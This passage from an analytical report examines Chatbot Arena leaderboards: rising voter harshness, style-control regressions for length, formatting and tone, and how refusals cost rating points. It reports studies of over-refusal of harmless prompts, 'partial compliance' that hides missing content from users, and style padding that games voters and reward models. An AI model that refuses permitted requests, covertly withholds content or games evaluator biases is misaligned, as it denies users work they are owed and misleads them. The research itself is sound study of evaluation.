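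An estimated 16% of voters gave accuracy no weight. This estimate assumes that nobody prefers wrong answers, but the data fit equally well if 10% of voters mildly prefer them. The AI judge also makes mistakes. When the researchers sorted its scores into low, middle and high, a second AI judge agreed on 81% of answers, so some errors that voters seemed to ignore may not have been errors. Petrova and colleagues cite work by Hosking and others that is consistent with the main result. It found that human ratings give too little weight to factual errors and favour answers that sound confident.

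### Unchanged models, harsher votes

The standards of voters as a whole can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that had stayed the same, either dated versions that companies promise not to alter or models with published weights. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

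Their regression gives each pair its own baseline:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023 + effects of the prompt

The baseline accounts for all fixed characteristics of the two models, so β measures only how votes on the same pair change. The researchers then tested other explanations by adding controls or restricting the votes.

| Possible cause | Test | Rise per month, in points |
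|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Adjust for language, subject, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Different prompts | Use only easy English prompts with one exchange | 1.30 |
| Hidden changes to models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Hidden changes to models | Use only models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Changes to the website | Compare votes only between one page change and the next | 1.03 |
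| Different voters | Follow the same identifiers for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same identifier and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

A change in prompts is the hardest of these causes to rule out. The log contains no text, and the recorded features of prompts explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair, so people could have begun asking harder questions in ways that the difficulty labels miss. The best check would use identical prompts. On prompts that the log marks as frequently repeated, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but with a standard error of 0.96 it could be zero. The rise also appears on easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages, so prompts are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

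There is stronger evidence that the voters themselves changed, although one identifier can cover several people on the same network. Newcomers became harsher too. For a given pair, their first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. They had no earlier recorded votes on Arena, so they probably brought higher expectations from using AI elsewhere. Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that expectations build up slowly. It is unclear from the votes whether people demanded more of an answer or noticed more of its faults.

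Voters' choices between two answers were much more stable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen by up to 9 points during 2023, but there were few votes and models then. Voters' higher standards therefore don't seem to have changed which models they prefer.

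"Both are bad" votes can change the gaps between scores. Suppose the fit counts each one as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues do in their ratings. If the share of votes that choose a winner falls from 70% to 56%, and the stronger model wins 66.5% of those votes both before and after, its lead shrinks from 82 points to 65.

The share of "both are bad" votes across all Arena battles barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the average rating of the models in battles rose by 245 points, so better models and higher voter standards roughly cancelled out. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes to test, 17 had a significant rise in their share of "both are bad" votes. A company that watched only this share would have concluded that its unchanged model was getting worse.

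Chen and colleagues found that old models can serve as a fixed reference. For each of the 18 models, they measured the monthly change on pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. This adjustment reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

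## Arena's style regressions: length, formatting and tone

Each vote covers an answer's length, layout and tone as well as its content. In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was clearly better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) suggested that presentation was part of the reason for the tie. LMSYS refitted the scores with extra terms for how each answer was written, a method it calls style control.

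### The regression

Chatbots often format their answers in Markdown, a notation that turns symbols in plain text into headers, bold type and lists. LMSYS counted each answer's tokens, headers, bold elements and lists, and added these four features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers in a battle differ on one feature, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The software estimates the four coefficients, which all models share, together with a separate score for each model. When two answers have the same style, the extra terms are zero, so a − b estimates the log-odds the two models would have if they wrote at equal length with equal formatting.

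To calculate z, LMSYS first divides the difference by the total:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

The difference in length divided by the combined length is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then standardises each feature, so one unit is one standard deviation and the coefficients are comparable.

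LMSYS cites an earlier method from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model. The paper fits a regression with a length term, then sets that term to zero. The term levels off as the difference in length grows, so a very long answer gains little over a long one.

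Dubois and colleagues also gave each model its own length coefficient, which a lab could exploit by shortening the answers its model was likely to get wrong. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' length and raise the model's adjusted score. To counter this, they penalised large length coefficients. Such manipulation would be harder on Arena, where all models share the same coefficients and one lab's battles have only a small effect on them.

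### Which models moved

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different features each time.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length is the dominant style factor in Arena's regressions. Its coefficient of 0.249 is equivalent to 43 Arena points, so if two models have equal scores, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of decisive votes. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists adds only 5 points.

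The formatting coefficients are about two to four times as large when the regression leaves out length. Heavily formatted answers tend to be long, so the formatting coefficients then include some of the effect of length. The length coefficient could likewise include the effect of some feature the regression leaves out.

A model's score falls by roughly the coefficient times its average z. A model whose answers average half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses about 22 points. The table shows how some models' ranks changed on the overall board, where models could share a rank.

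| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On the hard-prompts board, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd into a tie for 1st. LMSYS's summary also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

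Length has the largest coefficient, but controlling for it did not always change a model's rank the most. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it by eight. How far a model moves depends on its style and on how many other models have similar scores.

### Emoji and tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added each answer's emoji count and tone to the regression. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive, and instructed it to ignore the user's messages.

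| Feature | Coefficient | Without length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Cheerful answers did better than neutral ones, but emoji made almost no difference. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a more subdued style, rose.

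Only the differences between the tones' effects can be estimated, because every answer has exactly one tone label and adding the same amount to all five effects would change no prediction. The near-zero figure for very negative tone therefore means only that very negative answers did worse than positive ones and better than negative ones, not that the tone has no effect.

The raw results show the same order. Very negative answers won 65% of battles against negative ones and 54% against neutral ones, but only 40% against positive ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and preferred the chatbot that did it properly.

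A rare feature can also have a large effect even if its coefficient is small. Suppose one answer has a negative tone and the other doesn't in 4% of battles, which gives that feature a standard deviation of 0.2. If the study standardised its tone labels in the same way as the other features, a coefficient of −0.043 means that a negative tone lowers an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.043/0.2, or 0.215. That is 37 points, nearly as much as the effect of one standard deviation of length.

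Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles, equivalent to a lead of about 98 points. Part of that advantage comes from the models that write cheerfully and the length of their answers, which the regression accounts for separately. The study acknowledges that cheerful answers might also be better in ways the regression doesn't measure. A tone classifier may well label refusals as dismissive, in which case some of the penalty for a negative tone is a penalty for not answering.

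### From an option to the default

Arena first offered style control as an alternative view of its leaderboard. The April 2025 study still compared a style-controlled ranking with a separate overall one, but style control seems to have become the default by late August. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that its search board would use the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default for the time being, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the style-controlled text board as the default view in October 2026 and gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527.5 points on it. Carbon's narrow lead over Argon in November was therefore measured after adjusting for style.

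Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document boards both with and without style control. Its web development board has only one version.

The style coefficients appear to have changed little. The length coefficient was 0.249 in 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, though the second figure comes from a regression with more features. LMArena also described the style coefficients as fairly stable in its data from April to July 2025.

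In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the text, vision, search and document rankings. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles, and the terms correct for two patterns it noticed there. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier answers came from the same company. Correcting for screen position is uncontroversial because position has no bearing on an answer's quality, whereas extra length sometimes makes an answer better.

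### What the control removes

Arena's regression mostly deals with the common objection that better models simply write more, because it gives each model its own score, which absorbs that model's average advantage. The length coefficient therefore depends mainly on how results between the same models vary with the lengths of their answers. For example, the coefficient rises if Claude beats GPT more often when Claude's answer is unusually long.

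An answer may be unusually long because the model had more to say about that prompt. Suppose voters care only about correctness, and models A and B meet in 200 battles. In 100 of them, the question needs reasoning. A writes out the steps, which makes its answers one standard deviation longer and more often correct. It wins 80 of these battles. In the other 100, the two models' answers are equally long and equally good, and A wins 50.

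A has won 65% of the battles, so the ordinary fit puts it 108 points ahead. The style regression can match both halves of the data exactly, with a score gap of zero for the 50% win rate at equal length and a length coefficient of ln 4, or 1.39, for the 80% win rate in the other half. The style-controlled board therefore shows A and B as level, although A is more often correct and voters wanted only correctness.

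Now suppose that A's extra length in the first 100 battles was padding, and that it swayed voters. The votes and lengths would be the same, so the regression would still rank the models level, but this time it would be right. Votes and lengths alone can't distinguish the two cases, however many battles there are. LMSYS recognises the problem and gives a similar example, in which a written-out chain of reasoning makes an answer both longer and better.

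One way to separate them is to also measure correctness, as Fradkin and colleagues did by having an AI model score accuracy. The result then depends on how well that model spots errors.

Loading time is another feature that can be related to answer quality. On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that people associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. But models that reason before answering take longer, and the reasoning helps on hard prompts. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh, and the ordinary version fell to fourth. That control may have removed some of the benefit of reasoning along with any bias towards slow answers.

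On Showdown, a model whose answer was 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent's won 67% of the time, and one whose answer was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties making up most of the rest. These figures don't account for which models wrote the answers. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and adjusting for Markdown alone raised o3, whose answers were plainly formatted, from ninth to fifth.

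Liu (2026) tried to remove the effect of model quality in a different way, using about 98,000 battles from Arena's 2025 data. A regression on eleven style features, with no information about the models or the meaning of the text, could tell a randomly chosen win from a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time. For battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the figure was 58.5% using style and 53% using the models' identities. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models.

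The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Liu had selected pairs with similar win rates, so the models' identities were bound to predict little. The 58.5% figure is also not far above the 50% expected by chance, which leaves most of the outcome to other factors. Two models that are equally good overall can also give answers of very different quality to the same prompt, and the better answer may be longer or better organised. In these close match-ups the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of length had come from differences between the models.

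### Experiments that change the answers

The direct way to settle the question is to change the style without changing the content. Dubois and colleagues partly did this by giving the same models different instructions, such as telling them to give as much detail as possible or to answer concisely while still including everything necessary. The table shows the win rates against GPT-4-1106-preview's standard answers, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

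| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| The same, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| The same, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One line in the instructions moved GPT-4's win rate by more than 40 points, and controlling for length removed most of the difference. But asking for more detail also changes the content of the answers. Some users would find the detailed answers more useful, and for them length control corrects too much.

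GPT-4 Turbo, the AI model that voted in this experiment, seems to reward length more than people do. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, at a time when Arena had no style control. If Arena's voters had rewarded length as heavily as GPT-4 Turbo did, removing the effect of length from only one of the rankings should have made the two less alike. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

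In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had people and AI judges rate answers with deliberate flaws. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is stronger evidence than a regression on ordinary votes, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. But the study doesn't show how much of the penalty for short answers came from looking too brief and how much from leaving out something useful.

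Wu and Aji propose rating an answer's accuracy separately from its other qualities, each of which gets its own score. This considerably improved the AI judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'. Asking people to focus on accuracy may not help if they can't tell which answer is accurate.

In its 2024 post, LMSYS said it planned to run randomised trials of length and Markdown. A formatting trial would be simple to design, because software can strip the headers and bold type from a random half of answers without changing the words. A length trial would be harder, because almost any way of lengthening an answer adds or repeats some content.

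The number of votes needed depends on the size of the effect. By the same calculation as for a narrow lead between two models, a trial would have an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.249 with

(1.96 × 2 / 0.249)² ≈ 250 decisive votes

Detecting an effect as small as the 0.024 for headers would take about 27,000 votes. Arena collects enough votes for either trial, but a small company testing its own chatbot could probably run only the smaller one.

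### Charts in data-science reports

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) applied a similar regression to AI agents that analyse data. A user uploads a dataset and a request, two agents each write code and produce a full report, and the user picks the better one without knowing which model produced it. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first with 1,858 points and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 1,725.

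Those scores come from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In a separate analysis, Sun and colleagues added nine features of the reports and the process that produced them. The table gives the results for six of them. An odds ratio of 1.5 means a report's odds of winning are 1.5 times as high when it has one standard deviation more of the feature. Both columns of odds ratios adjust for which models were competing.

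| Feature | Win rate of the report with more | Odds ratio, one feature at a time | Odds ratio, all nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| Files | 67.2% | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| Words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| Pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

A higher word count is associated with winning when considered alone, but the association disappears once the regression includes figures, tables and running time (the interval for word count is 0.52 to 1.26). Figures matter much more here than length does on Arena, as their odds ratio of 1.68 is equivalent to about 90 points.

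An analysis with more figures may have explored the data more thoroughly. When users gave reasons for their votes, 61% mentioned completeness, 49% accuracy and 32% better charts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rating among votes that users attributed to accuracy, while Claude Opus 5 led on completeness and charts.

Sun and colleagues also had three AI judges compare 500 of the pairs. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for the judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, while the three judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

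This result fits the view that presentation can outweigh correctness, but it rests on 15 votes out of 37. The 95% margin is about 16 percentage points either way, so people might be choosing at random when looks and correctness conflict. The judges also decided which reports were more correct, so their usual preference for those reports is unsurprising.

### Bias or preference

Whether Arena should adjust for style depends partly on what a score is for. LMSYS's 2024 post describes style features as confounders, outside factors that distort a comparison. Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, which is more accurate. A model's training determines how long its answers are, and the length then affects the vote. Length is therefore one of the ways a model wins, and removing its effect from the score is a choice about which ways of winning should count.

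There is a good case for counting style. Headers or a table can help people find what they need in an answer, and someone who asks for a friendly message to a colleague is asking for a tone. LMArena lists tone, formatting and emotional resonance among the components of human preference. Sun and colleagues argue that people analysing their own data want to see the main findings quickly, and that an AI judge may undervalue a clear chart while rewarding a long list of caveats. A company choosing a model for a public chatbot should care about these qualities, and the leaderboard without style control is a better guide to which model its customers would pick.

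The case against counting style is strongest when users can't check the content. Someone who asks a medical question may choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, but would not want it after learning that it was wrong. Wu and Aji's result suggests that such mistakes are common. Style is also easy to change. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on preference comparisons fell the most places when the ranking controlled for length, as one would expect if their developers had exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers. Reward models can learn similar biases from human votes.

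Both boards rank models by votes, not correctness. The style-controlled board removes the average effect of a few countable features, including the effect of any useful content that usually comes with them, and leaves every other aspect of style in the score. Suppose a lab makes its model's answers one standard deviation longer without improving them. If the coefficient of 0.249 reflects how padding affects votes, the model gains 43 points on the ordinary board and almost nothing on the style-controlled one. If the lab instead trains the model to sound more confident, which the regression doesn't measure, any points it gains will appear on both boards.

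## Refusals on Arena: what declining a request costs

An answer can also lose because the model declines the request. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) measured how often such answers win in a public dataset of 57,477 Arena votes. Pasch kept only the 49,938 votes on conversations with a single prompt, because longer conversations can include attempts to talk a model out of a refusal.

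### Two kinds of refusal

A model makes an ethical refusal for reasons of safety, law or propriety, as when it won't explain how to hack a computer. It makes a technical refusal because of a limitation, such as having no access to the current gold price. Pasch treated disclaimers separately from both kinds of refusal, because in a disclaimer the model states a reservation but still attempts the task.

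To find refusals, Pasch searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", found about 6,700 battles containing them, and labelled both answers in 1,750 of those battles by hand. An answer that gave both ethical and technical reasons counted as ethical. Pasch then trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model often used to classify text, on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. It put 88% of the labelled answers kept out of training in the correct one of five categories. Its mistakes probably make refusals look less unpopular than they are, because normal answers win far more often and any mislabelled as refusals raise the refusals' win rate.

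| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones and almost never beat a normal answer. After Pasch adjusted for the model, answer length and how closely the answer matched the prompt, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

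Pasch suggests that people accept a technical refusal as a limit of the system but feel judged by an ethical one. The votes don't record reasons, and a simpler possible explanation is that the rival model's answer tends to be more useful when the refusal is ethical. The rival can usually write a crude joke that the other model declined to write, but if it gives today's gold price, it may have made the number up, and some voters will notice.

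### When voters are more forgiving

Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic filter for unsafe content, on every prompt that a model had refused on ethical grounds. The tool did not flag 70% of them, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of battles and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%.

Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly harmful. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't account for whether the other model also refused. If the other model also refused flagged prompts more often, refusals would lose less often even if voters were no more forgiving. The higher share of ties on flagged prompts, 45% compared with 38%, also fits this explanation. Refusals did best on prompts flagged for hate speech (17% wins) or illegal activity (15%), though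 the hate speech figure comes from only 41 prompts.

A refusal's wording also matters. Ethical refusals won 9 percentage points more often when they were one standard deviation longer, and 1.6 points more often when they were one standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt. Voters may have preferred longer refusals because they tend to include a reason or an alternative. For technical refusals, a closer match to the prompt added 2.5 points, but length made no clear difference.

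### The cost in Arena points

Suppose a model wins half its battles when it answers, but refuses a share r of prompts on ethical grounds and wins 4% of those. Its overall win rate is

0.50(1 − r) + 0.04r = 0.50 − 0.46r

A model that refuses 2% of prompts wins 49.1% of battles against an otherwise identical model that never refuses, which puts it about 6 rating points lower. Refusing 5% of prompts lowers its rating by about 16 points.

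This sum counts every tie as a loss for the model that refused. Arena's fit can instead count a tie as half a win or leave ties out. Pasch's text doesn't give the tie rate for ethical refusals against normal answers, so the table assumes 31%, the same as for normal answers. The last row uses the average over all opponents, including those that also refused.

| Treatment of ties | Value of a refusal, in wins | Cost of refusing 2% | Cost of refusing 5% |
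|---|---|---|---|
| Count as losses | 0.04 | 6 points | 16 points |
| Left out | 0.06 | 6 points | 15 points |
| Half a win, against normal answers | 0.195 | 4 points | 11 points |
| Half a win, all opponents | 0.285 | 3 points | 7 points |

Even the smaller figures matter at the top of the leaderboard, where Gemini 4 Carbon led by only 4 points in mid-November 2026. With a gap that small, a lab could gain or lose a place by changing how its model handles one prompt in fifty.

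Two per cent is a realistic refusal rate for models of that time. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts refusals of all kinds at about 2.5% of answers in a collection of LMSYS chats and under 1% in WildChat, another public collection of chatbot conversations.

The votes behind these estimates date from early 2024 or before, and Arena's default text ranking now adjusts for length. Refusals are usually short, so the adjustment probably restores some of the points they lose. It is unlikely to restore most of them, since Pasch's estimate of a 37-point penalty already adjusts for length.

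How many points a lab loses by refusing also depends on its rivals. If two models refuse the same prompts, neither gains on the other, and a lab loses points only where it refuses and its competitors don't. A cautious lab therefore loses few points when every other lab is cautious too, but any one lab can gain by being the first to refuse less.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this competition using Arena data. They estimated a discrete choice model, a statistical model of how people pick among options, for both whether users enter a risky prompt and which model then serves them best. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that forcing all models to follow the same moderation policy could increase proprietary models' market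 share. This prediction comes from votes on a free website, where price plays no part, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### Reversing the votes against refusals

*EvalTree* (2025) shows that refusals can lower a model's rank on a narrow set of Arena prompts. It sorts prompts into a tree of topics and ranks 64 models separately on each branch. On a branch about communication in sensitive contexts, the small open models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

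Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, reached a similar result without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each pair of answers into numbers that represent their meaning, then trained a sparse autoencoder to describe each pair by a few recurring differences. They left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Of the differences they found in the Arena data, refusing had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 percentage points when answers were equally long. Avoiding sexual or intimate descriptions lowered it by 14 points.

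Movva and colleagues then reversed votes in which people had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, and ranked the models again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. For an average model, a 112-point gain means about 16 more wins per 100 battles.

That is far more than the 6 to 16 points estimated above, partly because reversing a vote gives the refusing model a win, whereas the earlier estimate compares it with a model that answers and wins half the time. Leaving out coding and mathematics also makes refusals a larger share of what remains. The 112 points therefore show how a board that rewarded safe refusals would look, but they overstate what Claude lost by refusing.

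### Partial answers

A lab can refuse less without doing everything a user asks. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested alternatives to outright refusal on 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings. Each participant saw neutral questions, such as a request for classic jokes, with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. The user asking for jokes was either a humorist compiling a book or someone who wanted jokes to use against certain groups.

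The replies ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. Between these were a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which gives general information on the subject with no usable detail and no statement that anything is missing. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections lowered them by amounts between those two.

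Participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive, and the motive made almost no difference to their ratings. People who actually want to cause harm might react differently.

Pasch's figures suggest how much a lab could gain on Arena by replacing refusals with partial compliance. Answers with ethical disclaimers are not the same as partial compliance, but they also combine caution with some content. They won 27% of battles against normal answers and tied 31%. If ties count as half wins, a model that gave such answers to 5% of prompts would lose about 3 points, compared with 11 if it refused those prompts. The real gain might be smaller, because models probably add disclaimers to milder requests than the ones they refuse.

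Zheng and colleagues describe partial compliance as creating an illusion of compliance, so a user with a legitimate need may not realise that the answer is incomplete. Neither ratings nor votes would show this drawback. In a battle, the fuller answer beside the partial one would often reveal what is missing.

### AI judges are kinder

In a companion analysis, two AI models judged the same 49,938 battles. GPT-4o picked the ethical refusal 31% of the time and Llama 3 70B 27%, compared with 8% for people. The raw figures exaggerate the difference because people called many more ties. The table uses only decisive votes.

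| Share of decisive votes won | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The two AI judges rated technical refusals much as people did but were far more lenient towards ethical ones. Their developers had trained them to refuse some requests, which may also have taught the models to approve of refusals, but the data can't confirm this. A lab that tested a cautious model only with AI judges would underestimate how badly the model would do on Arena.

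Reward models also differ from each other in how they score refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge. Several gave flat refusals the top score when the user's motive was malicious, while two scored full compliance with openly harmful requests above refusal, whatever the motive. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the kinds of refusal, although people liked it best.

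### Did votes make labs refuse less?

Some leading models refuse less than their predecessors. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all of them, as OpenAI had said it would. Refusals of medical questions were already rare and also fell. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended medical questions in nine languages (about 16 of 3,600), while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% (about 2 of 3,600).

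The decline extends to requests that models arguably should refuse. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave two generations of models the same 726 prompts, which professional testers had written to draw out harmful answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused substantially less than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The share of prompts that produced a harmful answer rose from about 5% to 27% for the OpenAI models, and from under 3% to about 20% for the Claude models. (The paper's summary gives smaller increases, of 8 and 10 points, which don't match these rates.)

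Votes would push labs to refuse less, but so would several other pressures. In February 2025, shortly after the change of US administration, OpenAI announced that its moderation policy would prioritise "intellectual freedom", according to Dai and colleagues. Researchers had also been complaining about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and had built tests for it. One of these, *OR-Bench* (2024), shares two authors, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, with Arena's founding paper. A lab could cut refusals to do better on such a test without considering Arena votes.

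New training methods address over-refusal. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a small model on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, less harmful final answers received higher rewards, so a safe partial answer could score as well as a refusal. On harmless prompts, the model was rewarded for being helpful, so refusing earned nothing. A separate reward encouraged the model to consider harmful readings of a harmful prompt in its reasoning before giving a safe answer. Their stated aim is to help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and they don't mention leaderboard votes as a motive.

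Refusals have not declined everywhere. In Ford and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's newer Qwen model refused more than the older one. Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related topics rise in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in September. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that refusal rates on identical biology prompts ranged from 0.6% for three models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the deliberately harmless prompts.

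Some refusals now come from a separate classifier rather than the model that writes the answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on the hard version of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A lab can therefore train a model to refuse less while a classifier blocks more. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that moderation differs systematically between companies' chat websites and the APIs for the same models, so a model's refusals on one may not match those on the other.

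*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 answers and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds and shift the blame onto the user. Labs tuning refusals to please Arena's voters would probably avoid such moral judgements, which is a further reason to doubt that votes are the main cause.

Votes may still have contributed to the decline, since labs would have seen from them that users disliked refusals. But the labs' public reasons and the researchers' complaints are enough to explain much of it, and none of these studies traces a change in refusals to Arena.

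### People who don't get a vote

Someone who asks for a convincing phishing email can judge whether it is convincing and vote for the model that wrote it, but the people who would receive the email have no vote. Collecting more votes would measure users' satisfaction more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure the harm to victims.

People can express the opposite preference when asked a different question. Movva and colleagues also analysed HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic paid people to compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In that dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. Mixing such data with Arena votes gives a reward model contradictory training signals about refusals.

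Training a reward model on Arena votes alone teaches it to prefer less cautious answers. When Movva and colleagues did this, the model picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed up to 1,000 votes that had gone against refusals, it scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the test's other subjects.

Arena has long been able to identify some of these prompts. Chiang and colleagues flagged unsafe conversations on the platform with OpenAI's moderation tool, which Pasch later used on refused prompts. Excluding flagged prompts from the ranking would stop Arena from penalising refusals of the most obviously harmful requests, but it would remove only about 30% of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data. A cautious model would still lose most of the points it now loses by refusing. Many of those remaining losses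 would be for refusing harmless requests, where only the voter is affected, so the vote is a fair measure of the refusal's effect.

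## Llama 4 and the 2025 audit: choosing which model to submit

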